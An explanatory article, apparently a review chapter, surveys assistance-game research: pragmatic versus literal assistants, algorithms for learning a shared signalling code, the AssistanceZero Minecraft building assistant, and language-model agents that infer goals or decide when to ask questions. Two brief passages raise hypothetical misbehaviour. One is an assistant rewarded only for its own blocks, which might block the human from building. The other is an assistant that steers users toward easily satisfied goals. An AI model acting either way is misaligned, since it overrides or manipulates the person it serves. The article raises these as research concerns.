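She should therefore build at the side for the low shape and on top for the tall one. A pragmatic assistant works this out, so when she places a block at the side, its belief that she wants the low shape rises from 0.2 to 1, rather than only to 1/3, and it completes the correct shape.

The signal depends on the imagined assistant's slips, because if it never slipped, both of her moves would lead to the tall shape and she would have no reason to prefer either. The pragmatic assistant's certainty also depends on assuming that she is perfectly rational. If it instead models her as choosing between the moves according to these scores with β = 5, the block at the side raises its belief that she wants the low shape to 0.71, which is enough for it to build that shape. With β = 1, its belief reaches only 0.31, and it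 builds the tall one.

### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round produces the best possible pair of policies for the whole game if two conditions hold. First, no action can be a best signal for more than one goal. Second, the players must still be able to do as well after signalling as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks both conditions and lists the actions that signal each goal. Its running time is proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴬ|, and they compare the computation required to that of planning for an assistant that already knows the goal.

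The conditions are restrictive. Disjoint signals require at least as many human actions as goals. The person with twenty items on the table would need more than a million distinguishable first moves, one for each set of items she might want. The paperclip game fails both conditions because the human has only three options for infinitely many values of θ and, when she is close to indifferent, gives up a little reward to show it.

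Speech comes closer to meeting the conditions, since there are many sentences to choose from and most take little effort to say, but vague instructions like those given to CLIPS can still fit several goals. When one action is the best signal for several goals, the algorithm reports that the conditions fail and gives no policy. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such games to future work and tested the method only on simulated block-building.

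### What if people do not teach?

A pragmatic assistant may do worse than an IRL assistant if the human is not trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compared the two ways an assistant can be wrong about whether the human is teaching. A literal human acts as though nobody were learning from her, and a literal assistant interprets her that way. The block example shows what happens when the players do not match. Suppose the prior is right, so people want the low shape one time in five.

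| Human | Assistant | Right shape |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 100% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 80% |
| Literal | Literal | 80% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 60% |

The literal assistant always builds the tall shape, which is right four times in five. The pragmatic assistant fails when a literal human wants the tall shape but starts at the side, because it treats her arbitrary choice as a signal about which shape she wants.

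Milli and Dragan proved that no game with a shared reward can reverse this order, though some scores may be equal. The pragmatic assistant is a best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal one cannot raise the score. By definition, the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal human does. The literal assistant is a best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot raise the score either. An assistant that mistakes a literal human for a pedagogic one can therefore never do better than an assistant that mistakes a pedagogic human for a literal one.

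They then tested both assistants on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Some participants earned only their own points, while others also earned the points of a learner who would see their demonstration. The assistants had to infer from each demonstration which colours were safe. As expected from the proof, the pragmatic assistant did worse with literal people than the literal assistant did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal assistant was slightly more accurate even when people were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant.

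Part of the explanation is that people asked to teach did not always teach as the pedagogic model predicts. That model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated a population with the same mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell only to 90%, still higher than the literal assistant's. Real teachers must therefore also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

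A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's moves much better, but an assistant that used it was no better at guessing the safe colours. This can happen when people take a certain action only if they have one particular goal. The action then reveals the goal whatever probability the model gives the action, so correcting that probability improves the model's predictions but not its inferences.

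Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied in 2026 that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control over the outcome. The proof still holds, but the average scores don't measure this control. In the block game, nobody who starts from an unfavourable prior can get the low shape from a literal assistant, while a person who knows the code can get either shape from a pragmatic one. The reply is persuasive only if people learn the code, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test this with people.

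Malik and colleagues provide a little evidence about this from a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one based on IRL. Ten preferred the pragmatic robot, but it was clearly more successful only in the hardest games, which had five recipes. The researchers had told participants which robot was designed on the assumption that they would teach it, and ten of the 12 had a technical background, so the study does not show what untrained users would do.

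In Malik and colleagues' simulations, the human's behaviour mattered more than the assistant's model of her. Averaged over four kinds of assistant, the players made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught, about 70% when she acted as a rational expert, and 41% when she acted as an error-prone one. These results support Milli and Dragan's suggestion that researchers try to build assistants that are easier to teach, even if that means making them simpler.

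### Learning a code by playing

A person and an assistant without a shared code might develop one through repeated play. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published the first efficient algorithms that provably do this. In each of T rounds, the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. Her preference can change from round to round, but not in response to the players' earlier actions.

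They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the players' total reward with a share α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight:

regret = α × (total for the best fixed pair) − (total the players earned)

With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, regret under their algorithms grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4). The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least about 63% of what the best pair would have earned. If the players can agree on a code before they start, regret grows only at about √T, so halving the average regret takes about four times as many rounds instead of sixteen.

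The running time is polynomial in the number of rounds, actions and preferences, although the number of possible policy pairs is exponential. Even with ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion.

The guarantee is 63% rather than 100% because starting with the largest option can rule out the best combination. Suppose a diner has two buttons and might want any of six dishes, and the assistant can serve one of three platters. Platter A has dishes 1, 2, 3 and 4, platter B has 1, 2 and 5, and platter C has 3, 4 and 6. Each button can call for only one platter, so the players have to choose two. If they start with A, the largest, they can cover only five dishes, whereas B and C together cover all six. Checking every combination is easy with three platters but infeasible with thousands of platters and hundreds of buttons.

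This is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any maximum coverage problem into an assistance game in which the human's actions serve only as signals. An efficient algorithm that learned to earn a larger share in every such game would also solve the hard coverage problems, so none can exist unless RP = NP. Most complexity theorists think RP = NP is false, since it would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem in NP.

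The same structure makes 63% achievable, because each extra button adds less when the existing ones already cover many dishes. This property is called submodularity, and efficient approximation methods exist for problems that have it. In the new algorithms, the human plans policies for both players, changes them rarely, and carries out her own part. The assistant needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. It learns by trial and error which response earns the most reward after each human action, and adapts when the best response changes. In the faster version, the human announces each change with a prearranged sequence of actions and then spells out the assistant's new policy in code.

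No ordinary user would follow such a procedure, so the guarantee does not describe an assistant working with a real person. It would also fail if the human's preferences could change in the worst possible way in response to the players' past choices. In one such game, with two human actions and three preferences, any pair of learners scores on average at least one sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed pair. Each round is also a single exchange. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of longer tasks with a constant preference, which is the setting of the original CIRL game.

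The hardness result applies more widely than the guarantee. Even when a game lasts one round and its rules are known in advance, finding a pair of policies that earns more than 63% of the best possible reward is NP-hard in the worst case. The difficulty comes from having too few signals for too many goals, not from planning over future beliefs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's conditions avoid it by requiring separate signals for every goal. But a worst-case result does not show that ordinary tasks are this hard, and an assistant that must distinguish only a few dozen preferences may find a good code easily.

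## What happened when the method was scaled up to building houses in Minecraft?

In Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes, a player who starts to lay a floor could have any of an enormous number of houses in mind. In July 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues presented an assistance game based on this situation, along with AssistanceZero, an algorithm for solving it. They estimate that the game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Computing the best policy exactly is infeasible at this size, so they looked for one good enough to help real players.

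### A house that only one player can see

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air as a type. At every step, each player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, place a block or break one. Placing a block means choosing a cell and a type, which gives 11,000 possibilities. In total there are over 20,000 actions, including some for handing blocks to the other player that this version of the game does not use. Most actions are impossible at any given moment, because players can reach only nearby cells and cannot break air.

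Only the human sees the house she has to build, so the reward parameters θ are the complete target grid. The houses come from CraftAssist, a dataset for which people built any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger ones to fit and tested the assistant only on houses that were not in the training set.

The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), which is the smallest number of blocks that somebody would have to place or break to turn the current grid into the target. Both players score the amount by which a step reduces this distance:

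R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct block earns 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1, and moving or waiting earns nothing. (The paper's printed formula has the two distances the other way round, which would reward mistakes, but its text gives the signs as they are here.)

Suppose the assistant thinks that an empty cell should contain stone with probability p and should otherwise stay empty. Placing a stone there is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the assistant gains from acting only if p is above one half. For some jobs, it can be confident enough to act early. For example, once the human has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out while knowing almost nothing else about the house. It needs much more specific information to add the final decorations.

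Both players have unlimited blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues also wrote a version in which players have to gather their materials, but in that version an assistant could help just by gathering them. To make training practical, they used their own simplified simulator, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft and connects to the real game when a person wants to play.

### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do nothing

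With the human's policy fixed, the game becomes an assistance POMDP. In the first experiments, that policy was a neural network that imitated recorded players. Laidlaw and colleagues started with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. It plays many episodes and makes an action more likely if it is followed by more reward than expected, and less likely if it is followed by less. PPO had no trouble with the building itself, finishing 96% of the house within five minutes when it could see the target.

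An assistant trained with PPO barely helped when the target house was hidden from it. Over 1,000 test houses, the simulated human finished an average of 70.8% of the house alone and 71.6% with the assistant, and placed or broke about 200 blocks in both cases.

Laidlaw and colleagues blame PPO's failure on noise in the reward. Suppose the assistant places a block that has a 70% chance of being right. The move gains 0.4 points on average, but it loses a point 30% of the time. The shared score also depends on everything the human does over an episode of up to 1,500 steps. PPO has to detect the 0.4-point average gain despite this noise, while learning from the same score which house the human is building. Early in training, it much more easily learns that placing and breaking blocks lose points, because the untrained assistant does both more or less at random and most of those moves are wrong.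 The assistant then stops doing either, so it can't find out when a block would have been right.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of settings to get around this. The best one removed the network's memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. This assistant built 7.2% of the house. But rewarding it only for its own blocks changes the problem, and they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself. When they also trained the PPO network to predict the house as a side task, the best assistant's share fell to 2.8%.

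### Predict the house, then plan

AssistanceZero includes the prediction in its planning. It extends AlphaZero, a 2017 algorithm that plays chess and Go better than any human. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves, using a neural network to suggest which ones to simulate. This works because the rules of chess determine what each move does and who has won. The Minecraft assistant knows what the grid will look like after it places a block, but it doesn't know whether the block will earn a point or what the human will do next, so AssistanceZero predicts both.

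A single network reads the history of play and produces four outputs:

- The policy output gives a probability for each action the assistant might take.
- The value output estimates the total discounted reward still to come.
- The goal output gives, for each cell, the probability of each of the ten block types in the finished house.
- The human-action output gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

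The goal output serves as the assistant's belief. No program could apply Bayes' rule to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses one at a time, so the network learns from examples to predict the probabilities directly from the history. It treats each cell separately, so its output cannot show that two cells are linked, for instance that either both are windows or neither is. But the reward for placing a block depends only on the cell it goes into, so the probabilities for that cell are enough to calculate the expected reward.

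AssistanceZero chooses each move by running simulations (100 during training) using Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation goes as follows.

1. Starting from the current history h, pick the assistant action a with the highest score

   Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)).

Here Q is the average result of a in the simulations so far, π is the probability of a under the policy output, N(h, a) is the number of times the search has tried a from h, and N(h) is the total number of tries from h. The second part of the score favours actions that the network recommends and the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the weight of this part.
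2. Draw a human action at random from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the new grid, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted block types.
4. Add both actions to the history and repeat from step 1 until the simulation reaches a history that the search has not visited.
5. Run the network on this new history and use its value output to estimate the rewards that would follow. Use that estimate, plus the rewards collected on the way, to update Q for each action that led there.

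After the last simulation, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often.

The network processes simulated histories the same way as real ones, so its predictions change as the simulated human acts. If she adds a block at the top of a wall, the rest of that simulation uses the belief the assistant would have after seeing it. Unlike CLIPS, the search can therefore assign some value to waiting and watching. It is unclear how much value it assigns in practice, because the search cannot look far ahead with 100 simulations and so many actions to consider.

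Between rounds of play, the network learns from the recorded episodes. The assistant can't see the house while it plays, but the training program has access to it and can use it as the correct answer. Training reduces a weighted sum of five penalties, which the network receives at each recorded step. In the table, KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

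| Output | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | KL(search's distribution over actions ‖ policy output) | 1 |
| Value | (value output − discounted reward that followed)² | 0.01 |
| Goal | −log(probability given to the true house) | 3 |
| Goal | KL(current prediction ‖ prediction made when the step was recorded) | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | −log(probability given to the action she took) | 1 |

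The first penalty trains the policy output to produce immediately what the search found only after many simulations. The fourth keeps the goal output closer to its earlier predictions, because it tended to overfit to the most recent houses in training. In a smaller test, the assistant built 18% of the house without this fourth penalty and 25% with it. The assistant contributed nothing when the network had no memory.

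With the imitation-based human, the results on the test houses were as follows.

| Assistant | House finished | Blocks the human placed or broke | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

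AssistanceZero saved the human 42 actions, and together they finished more of the house than the human did alone. The last row shows that AssistanceZero's policy output alone did just as well, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during the test. It may have come from extra computation during training, because AssistanceZero ran 100 simulations before every training move while PPO ran none, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the two at equal training compute. The results are strong evidence that combining prediction with search works in this game, but weaker evidence that PPO could never learn to help.

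### Which simulated human to train with

An assistant that works well with a simulated human can still misread real people, as Woodward and colleagues' fruit-collecting networks did. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared eight human models before they invited people to play with their AI assistant. To build and check these models, they recorded 18 episodes in which five people built houses. The person built alone in nine episodes and was helped by an experienced Minecraft player in the other nine. The helper couldn't see the target house, and the two players could communicate only by watching each other.

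Two of the models maximise reward. One uses PPO, set up to approximate Boltzmann rationality, and the other uses AlphaZero. Three more use behaviour cloning, which trains a network on recordings to predict a person's next action. One of these learned from the solo episodes, one from the assisted episodes and one from all 18. The last three each combine one of the cloned networks with search, using a method called piKL.

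The researchers judged the models partly by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actions people took. For the models that learned from recordings, they left one of the five people out of training at a time and tested on that person, according to the instructions for the released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*. They also measured how quickly each model built a house by itself. The table lists the versions of the cloned and piKL models that used all 18 episodes.

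| Human model | Cross-entropy on people building alone | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, the cloned network typically gave about 15% probability to the action a person took, and the AlphaZero model gave about 0.1%. The PPO model scored worse than a uniform guess among 20,000 actions (about 9.9), which can happen only if a model gives high probability to the wrong actions.

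The reward-maximising models build more than twice as much as people do in the first five minutes, so they do not pause and make mistakes the way people do. The reward also provides little information about the order in which someone will build. Every correct block earns one point, so a person can start with the near wall or the far one and score about the same. People have habits about the order they build in, but a model trained only on the reward cannot learn them.

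The cloned network learns the habits but builds poorly. Its small errors take it into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors. After 20 minutes it has finished 71% of the house, compared with 95% for people.

piKL corrects this by letting the simulated human plan. It runs the same kind of search as AssistanceZero, with the target house visible and the cloned network's probabilities in place of π. The result is a compromise between earning reward and acting like the recordings, and the constant c decides where the compromise falls. At c = 10, the model finished 60% of the house in five minutes, much faster than people. At c = 50, it predicted their actions slightly better but finished only 36%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30, which came closest to people's speed while losing little accuracy.

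They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with every model. Assistants trained with piKL humans generally did best, and those trained with reward-maximising humans did worst. This raises a concern about the theory, because much of the earlier work on assistance games, including the proofs about teaching, assumes a rational or Boltzmann-rational human.

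The best models also depart from the theory, in which the human's policy depends only on the current state and θ. The cloned network predicted people better when it could also use their earlier actions. One reason may be that people differ in skill, so if someone has been building slowly for a while, the model can predict that she will continue to build slowly.

The piKL human model plans as if the assistant will do nothing. It therefore never chooses a block because of what the assistant might infer from it, so any teaching in its behaviour has to come from the recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues say their assistant learned to understand pragmatic communication. The assistant does draw inferences from what people build, but little in this training would have taught it to treat their actions as deliberate signals.

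### Against assistants trained by imitation

After choosing the piKL human model, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training resembles that of commercial products. The first represents code-completion tools such as GitHub Copilot. They generated 10,000 episodes of the cloned human model building houses, removed the target house from the data, and trained a network to predict the model's next action. As an assistant, the network acts when it can predict that action with high confidence and otherwise mostly waits.

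The second stands in for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage before RLHF in which a language model learns to imitate answers written by people. The researchers trained the first network further to imitate the experienced player who had acted as the assistant in the recordings. They tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the best.

| Assistant | House finished | Blocks the human placed or broke | Built by the assistant |
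|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The human model's action totals are higher than in the earlier table because the piKL model builds more of the house than the cloned one does. AssistanceZero saved the human model 66 actions out of 245, and SFT saved it four.

The gap is very wide, but the comparison favoured AssistanceZero in two ways. AssistanceZero had trained with the same simulated human used in the test, and the SFT assistant had not. AssistanceZero could also practise in simulation for millions of steps, while the SFT assistant had only nine episodes of one expert to imitate, far fewer examples than companies use to fine-tune language models. The comparison shows that an assistance game can make good use of very few recordings of people, but not how well imitation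 would work with plenty of data.

### Sixteen real players

A study with real players removed the first of these advantages. Laidlaw and colleagues gave each of the 16 participants a different house from the test set, shown in the game as a transparent blueprint that only the participant could see. Participants built their house once alone for practice and then four more times: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human player. Because people get faster at a house they have already built, the researchers balanced the order of these four conditions across participants. None of the assistants, including the human one, had seen the houses before. Participants did not know which assistant they were playing with, or whether the three differed.

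After each round, participants rated the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The average ratings, with 90% confidence intervals, were:

- SFT assistant: 1.7 ± 0.3
- AssistanceZero: 3.1 ± 0.4
- Human expert: 4.0 ± 0.5

AssistanceZero thus closed about three-fifths of the gap between the SFT assistant and the expert. People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 16 participants, but the ratings leave little doubt that AssistanceZero was more helpful than the SFT assistant, which participants described as no help at all.

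AssistanceZero's responses to corrections impressed participants most. In one recorded game, it had built the stone walls one block too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped to break the others. Nobody had programmed a rule for this. Walls in the training houses usually have level tops, so a network trained on those houses can treat one broken block as evidence against the whole top row. Once the probability that those cells should be empty rises above one half, breaking the blocks has a higher expected reward than leaving them. An assistant that gave its own guess more weight than the player's judgement would have put the broken block back.

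Similarly, after watching a player begin a roof, the assistant continued it while the player worked on another part of the house. In the study, the assistant ran only 20 simulations per move, about as many as an ordinary gaming graphics card could run in real time.

The method later reached the public through a demonstration called BlockAssist. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, it followed the AssistanceZero setup and retrained the assistant on each player's recorded games. Gensyn has since stopped maintaining it.

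### What the assistant knew in advance

Minecraft greatly enlarged the set of possible goals, but as in the earlier experiments, the designers specified the form of the reward. They trained the assistant on the assumptions that people want houses, that each house is a definite arrangement of blocks, and that every correct block is worth the same. This training did not prepare it for someone who wants a bridge, or who cares more about the view from a window than about matching a blueprint. The training and test houses both came from CraftAssist, so the tests show that the assistant can handle new houses, but they don't show that it can handle other kinds of goal.

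The participants didn't choose their houses either. Each copied a complete blueprint that never changed. People who build for pleasure often start with only a rough idea of the house and decide the rest as they go, and the study did not test whether AssistanceZero could help them do that.

Training depended on knowing the reward. The goal output was trained on the true house in every episode, and the piKL human could plan only because a program could score her progress exactly. Her search made up for what the cloned network had not learned about building, which is partly why 18 recordings were enough. If nobody could calculate the reward for a task, the assistant's designers would need another source of correct answers for training, and probably many more recordings.

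Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not run a full RLHF baseline, for two main reasons. The first is that RLHF usually treats the assistant as the only agent, so its standard techniques are hard to apply when there is a second player. The second is that RLHF for language models compares single replies, and the Minecraft equivalent would be comparing single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. They add that SFT alone often comes close to RLHF in language models.

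These are good reasons for not copying the usual procedure exactly. But raters could have compared longer stretches of play, since a minute of building is much easier to judge than one step. The SFT assistant was also so weak here that its score is a poor guide to what further training on human ratings could have achieved. The experiment therefore shows that AssistanceZero beats imitation of a few expert episodes, but not whether it would beat RLHF.

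AssistanceZero also has no guarantee of how close it comes to the best possible assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count it among the methods that perform well in experiments but have not been proven to play assistance games optimally. The human expert was rated higher, so there was room for improvement, although the expert could also draw on years of experience with people and houses outside the game.

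The players and the assistant could not talk to each other. The assistant could not ask how high the walls should be, and the players could correct it only by building or breaking something. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models, with chat messages as the actions, but the network in Minecraft relied on a fixed list of actions and a goal it could represent cell by cell. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues wrote in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (September 2026) that existing solvers for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot be applied when both the conversation and the goals are in ordinary language.

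## Can a language-model agent reason about what its user wants?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model talks with a user and uses tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, on their behalf. Unlike the Minecraft assistant, it has no fixed list of actions and no grid on which to mark the goal. Its user might want anything that words can describe, and usually describes only part of what they want.

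Ordinary models tend to commit to a task too soon. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models vague requests from a simulated user, such as "I need something to keep him busy" from someone who wants a toy excavator. The models could ask questions before committing to one of 15 candidate tasks. On average, they picked the right one in 22% of shopping requests, 28% of professional assignments and 32% of command-line jobs. People in the same setting reached 48%, though the best single model scored 54% in shopping and 61% on the command-line jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models typically committed after one or two turns. Dai and colleagues had switched the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so these figures are for quick replies.

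Developers can train a model to ask better questions, or they can leave the model unchanged and build a program around it that keeps a belief about the user and uses that belief to choose what to do next.

### Goals that nobody listed

CIRL draws θ once, from a set the designer specified. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a shopping agent to explain why this fails in conversation. A user asks for cake ingredients. She then says it should be a vanilla cake for twelve, rules out dairy in reply to a question, and eventually cares about brands. No designer could list all such goals in advance, and she may have had no opinion about brands until she saw the choice. If the right goal is missing from the assistant's list, the assistant will divide its belief among wrong ones, as CLIPS would have done if the person had wanted the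 exit instead of a gem.

Ma and colleagues therefore replace θ with a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. They call this an open-universe assistance game. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. If the conversation can change what the user wants, an ideal assistant might get more reward by steering her towards goals that are easy to satisfy, a problem that CIRL does not have. Their method does not search for such strategies, but a stronger solver might find them.

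The method, GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue"), makes no claim to solve the game optimally. It prompts language models to do four jobs:

1. **Propose.** After an exchange, a model writes several new lists of what the user might want, with up to eight items each. A list can include things she has only hinted at.
2. **Prune.** A model removes lists that the conversation has made irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive. A placeholder for "something else" always stays.
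3. **Rank.** A model looks at pairs of lists and chooses the one that better fits the conversation.
4. **Act.** A model receives the lists that have passed the ranking and those that have not, and chooses an action or a topic to ask about.

The assistant ranks the lists by comparing them in pairs. The winner of a comparison gets two win points and the loser gets two loss points. If both lists seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. A list's estimated win rate is α/(α + β), where α is its win points plus 1 and β is its loss points plus 1. The assistant acts on a list if this rate is at least 0.85 and the variance of the estimate is at most 0.02. A list that wins all three of its comparisons passes, with α = 7, β = 1 and a rate of 0.875. A list that loses one comparison needs eight wins to pass.

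A win rate measures how a list compares with its rivals, not how likely it is to be right. Several lists can therefore pass 0.85 at once, and a poor list can win because its rivals are worse. Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions, treating the possible answers as goals. In one version, the candidates were four rephrasings of each of the five options, so the right answer was always among them. In the other, a model wrote ten candidates, which might not include the right answer.

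| Method | Right answer listed | Candidates written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 100% | 33% |
| Asking for the likeliest candidate | 59–63% | 32–34% |
| Asking for a probability for each candidate | 56–61% | 27–33% |
| Answering without candidates | – | 33–37% |

Comparing pairs was clearly the best way to find a goal that was on the list, but it gave no advantage when the model had to write the list first. Proposing goals is therefore the weak point. This weakness matters less in a real conversation than in this test, because a user can name the missing goal herself.

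Ma and colleagues then tested GOOD on three kinds of task. A shopping agent filled a basket for ten invented customers, one of whom wanted a lemon cake and was allergic to nuts. A simulated household robot made breakfast or tidied a desk. A coding agent wrote short Python functions and fixed five reported bugs. They compared GOOD with an agent that saw the whole conversation and with one that saw only a summary. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both on the finished task, at a slightly higher cost per round. The gaps were larger in the household and coding tasks than in shopping, where many different baskets would suit the same customer. But these results compare the best of GOOD's seven combinations of method and models with a single version of each rival.

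A language model played the user in all of these conversations, and another language model scored them. In a smaller study, people recruited online rated some of the results. For shopping baskets, they gave GOOD's two versions 75% and 77%, compared with 65% for the agent with the full conversation. For household actions, they gave GOOD's versions 63% and 62%, compared with 44% for that agent. These ratings are the best evidence that tracking goals helped. Ma and colleagues also report that the model judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the household tasks, but the printed averages show that each correlation was calculated from only three data points. In the household tasks, the judge's scores for GOOD's two versions differed by 28 points, while people's differed by less than 2.

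GOOD's largest lead was in interpretability, a score for whether an evaluator can trace each action to a stated belief about the user's goals. The scoring rules penalise any system that does not display such beliefs, and none of the rivals did. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is by design, so it is not evidence of which agent a user would find easier to understand.

### When is a question worth asking?

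GOOD uses a prompt to determine whether the assistant should ask a question or continue with the task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate which to do instead. In their conversational assistance game, the state includes everything the two players have said, and θ is the user's intent, written as a sentence. The reward is the quality of the final result minus a penalty for the user having to read, write and put up with wrong answers.

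Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn did in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user means the original. The right name is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0, and asking which film they mean costs c. If the conversation ends with the assistant's answer, its options are worth:

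- Answering now: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
- Asking first: 1 − c

Asking pays if it costs less than 0.4. Now suppose the user can correct a wrong answer, at a cost of k, and then gets the right one. Answering now becomes worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − k) = 1 − 0.4k,

so asking pays only if c is less than 0.4k. If a correction costs 0.2, the question has to cost less than 0.08. If a question and a correction cost the same, the assistant should never ask, because the user would have to answer every question but would have to correct only four answers in ten.

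This assumes that a wrong answer does no damage before the user corrects it. If it does damage worth h, asking is the better choice when c is less than 0.4(k + h). The damage is close to zero when the user wants the name of an actor, but it could be larger than everything else in the calculation when the assistant is about to delete a folder.

Many earlier methods have the assistant ask the question that most reduces its uncertainty, and keep asking until it is sure enough. That can waste the user's time on questions whose answers wouldn't affect what the assistant does, like the household robot's question about where to hide from aliens.

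### How REVOIR estimates the two values

No program can go through every intent that a sentence could express, so REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose, uses a language model to approximate the calculation. In the question-answering version, each turn goes as follows.

1. The model writes five readings of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing the scores by their total gives the belief. If only two readings had scored above zero, with 9 and 6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.
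2. It drafts an answer and rates it against every reading. The average, weighted by the belief and reduced by the cost of reading the answer, is the immediate value of acting. If the user can make corrections, REVOIR adds the expected value of a second attempt. It takes the chance of a correction to be 1 minus the weight of the leading reading, which in the film example is 0.4.
3. It writes five possible questions. For each one, it imagines the user's reply under every reading, updates the belief, drafts the answer it would then give and rates that. The average, minus the costs, is the value of asking.
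4. It asks the best question if that is worth more than acting, and otherwise answers.

Bayes' rule would give an exact belief, with the language model supplying the probability of each message. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided those probabilities because typos and text length can change them without changing the meaning. The verbal scores are a rougher substitute. Like GOOD, REVOIR is likely to go wrong if none of the interpretations it generates is correct.

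The penalties for messages are also crude. The penalty is zero up to a word limit, then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. With a limit of 100 words, a 150-word question has a penalty of 0.5 and a 20-word question has none, so asking several short questions in a row is penalized no more than asking one.

REVOIR plans only one question ahead. Suppose a flight booking is worth 1 if the date and the airport are both right and 0 otherwise, and the assistant has an even chance of guessing each. Booking now has an expected value of 0.25. One answer raises this to 0.5, and two raise it to 1. If each question carries a penalty of 0.3, REVOIR compares 0.25 with 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and books, although asking both questions would have yielded 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. It would avoid this mistake only if it evaluated a single question about both the date and the airport.

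Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had earlier used a similar rule with a fixed penalty per question and a prepared set of questions to choose from. They tested it on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It equalled or beat the best rival method in 18 of 20 conditions, although the rivals were tuned for each condition and it needed no tuning. It did less well when the penalty was high. In a game that mixed animals and diseases, it led the best rival by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question, but trailed by 0.90 at 0.10 and by 0.96 at 0.20. At the highest penalty, the best policy was to ask nothing and score 0, but the method still asked questions. The model may have overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that its stated probabilities were fairly reliable for animals but less so for diseases.

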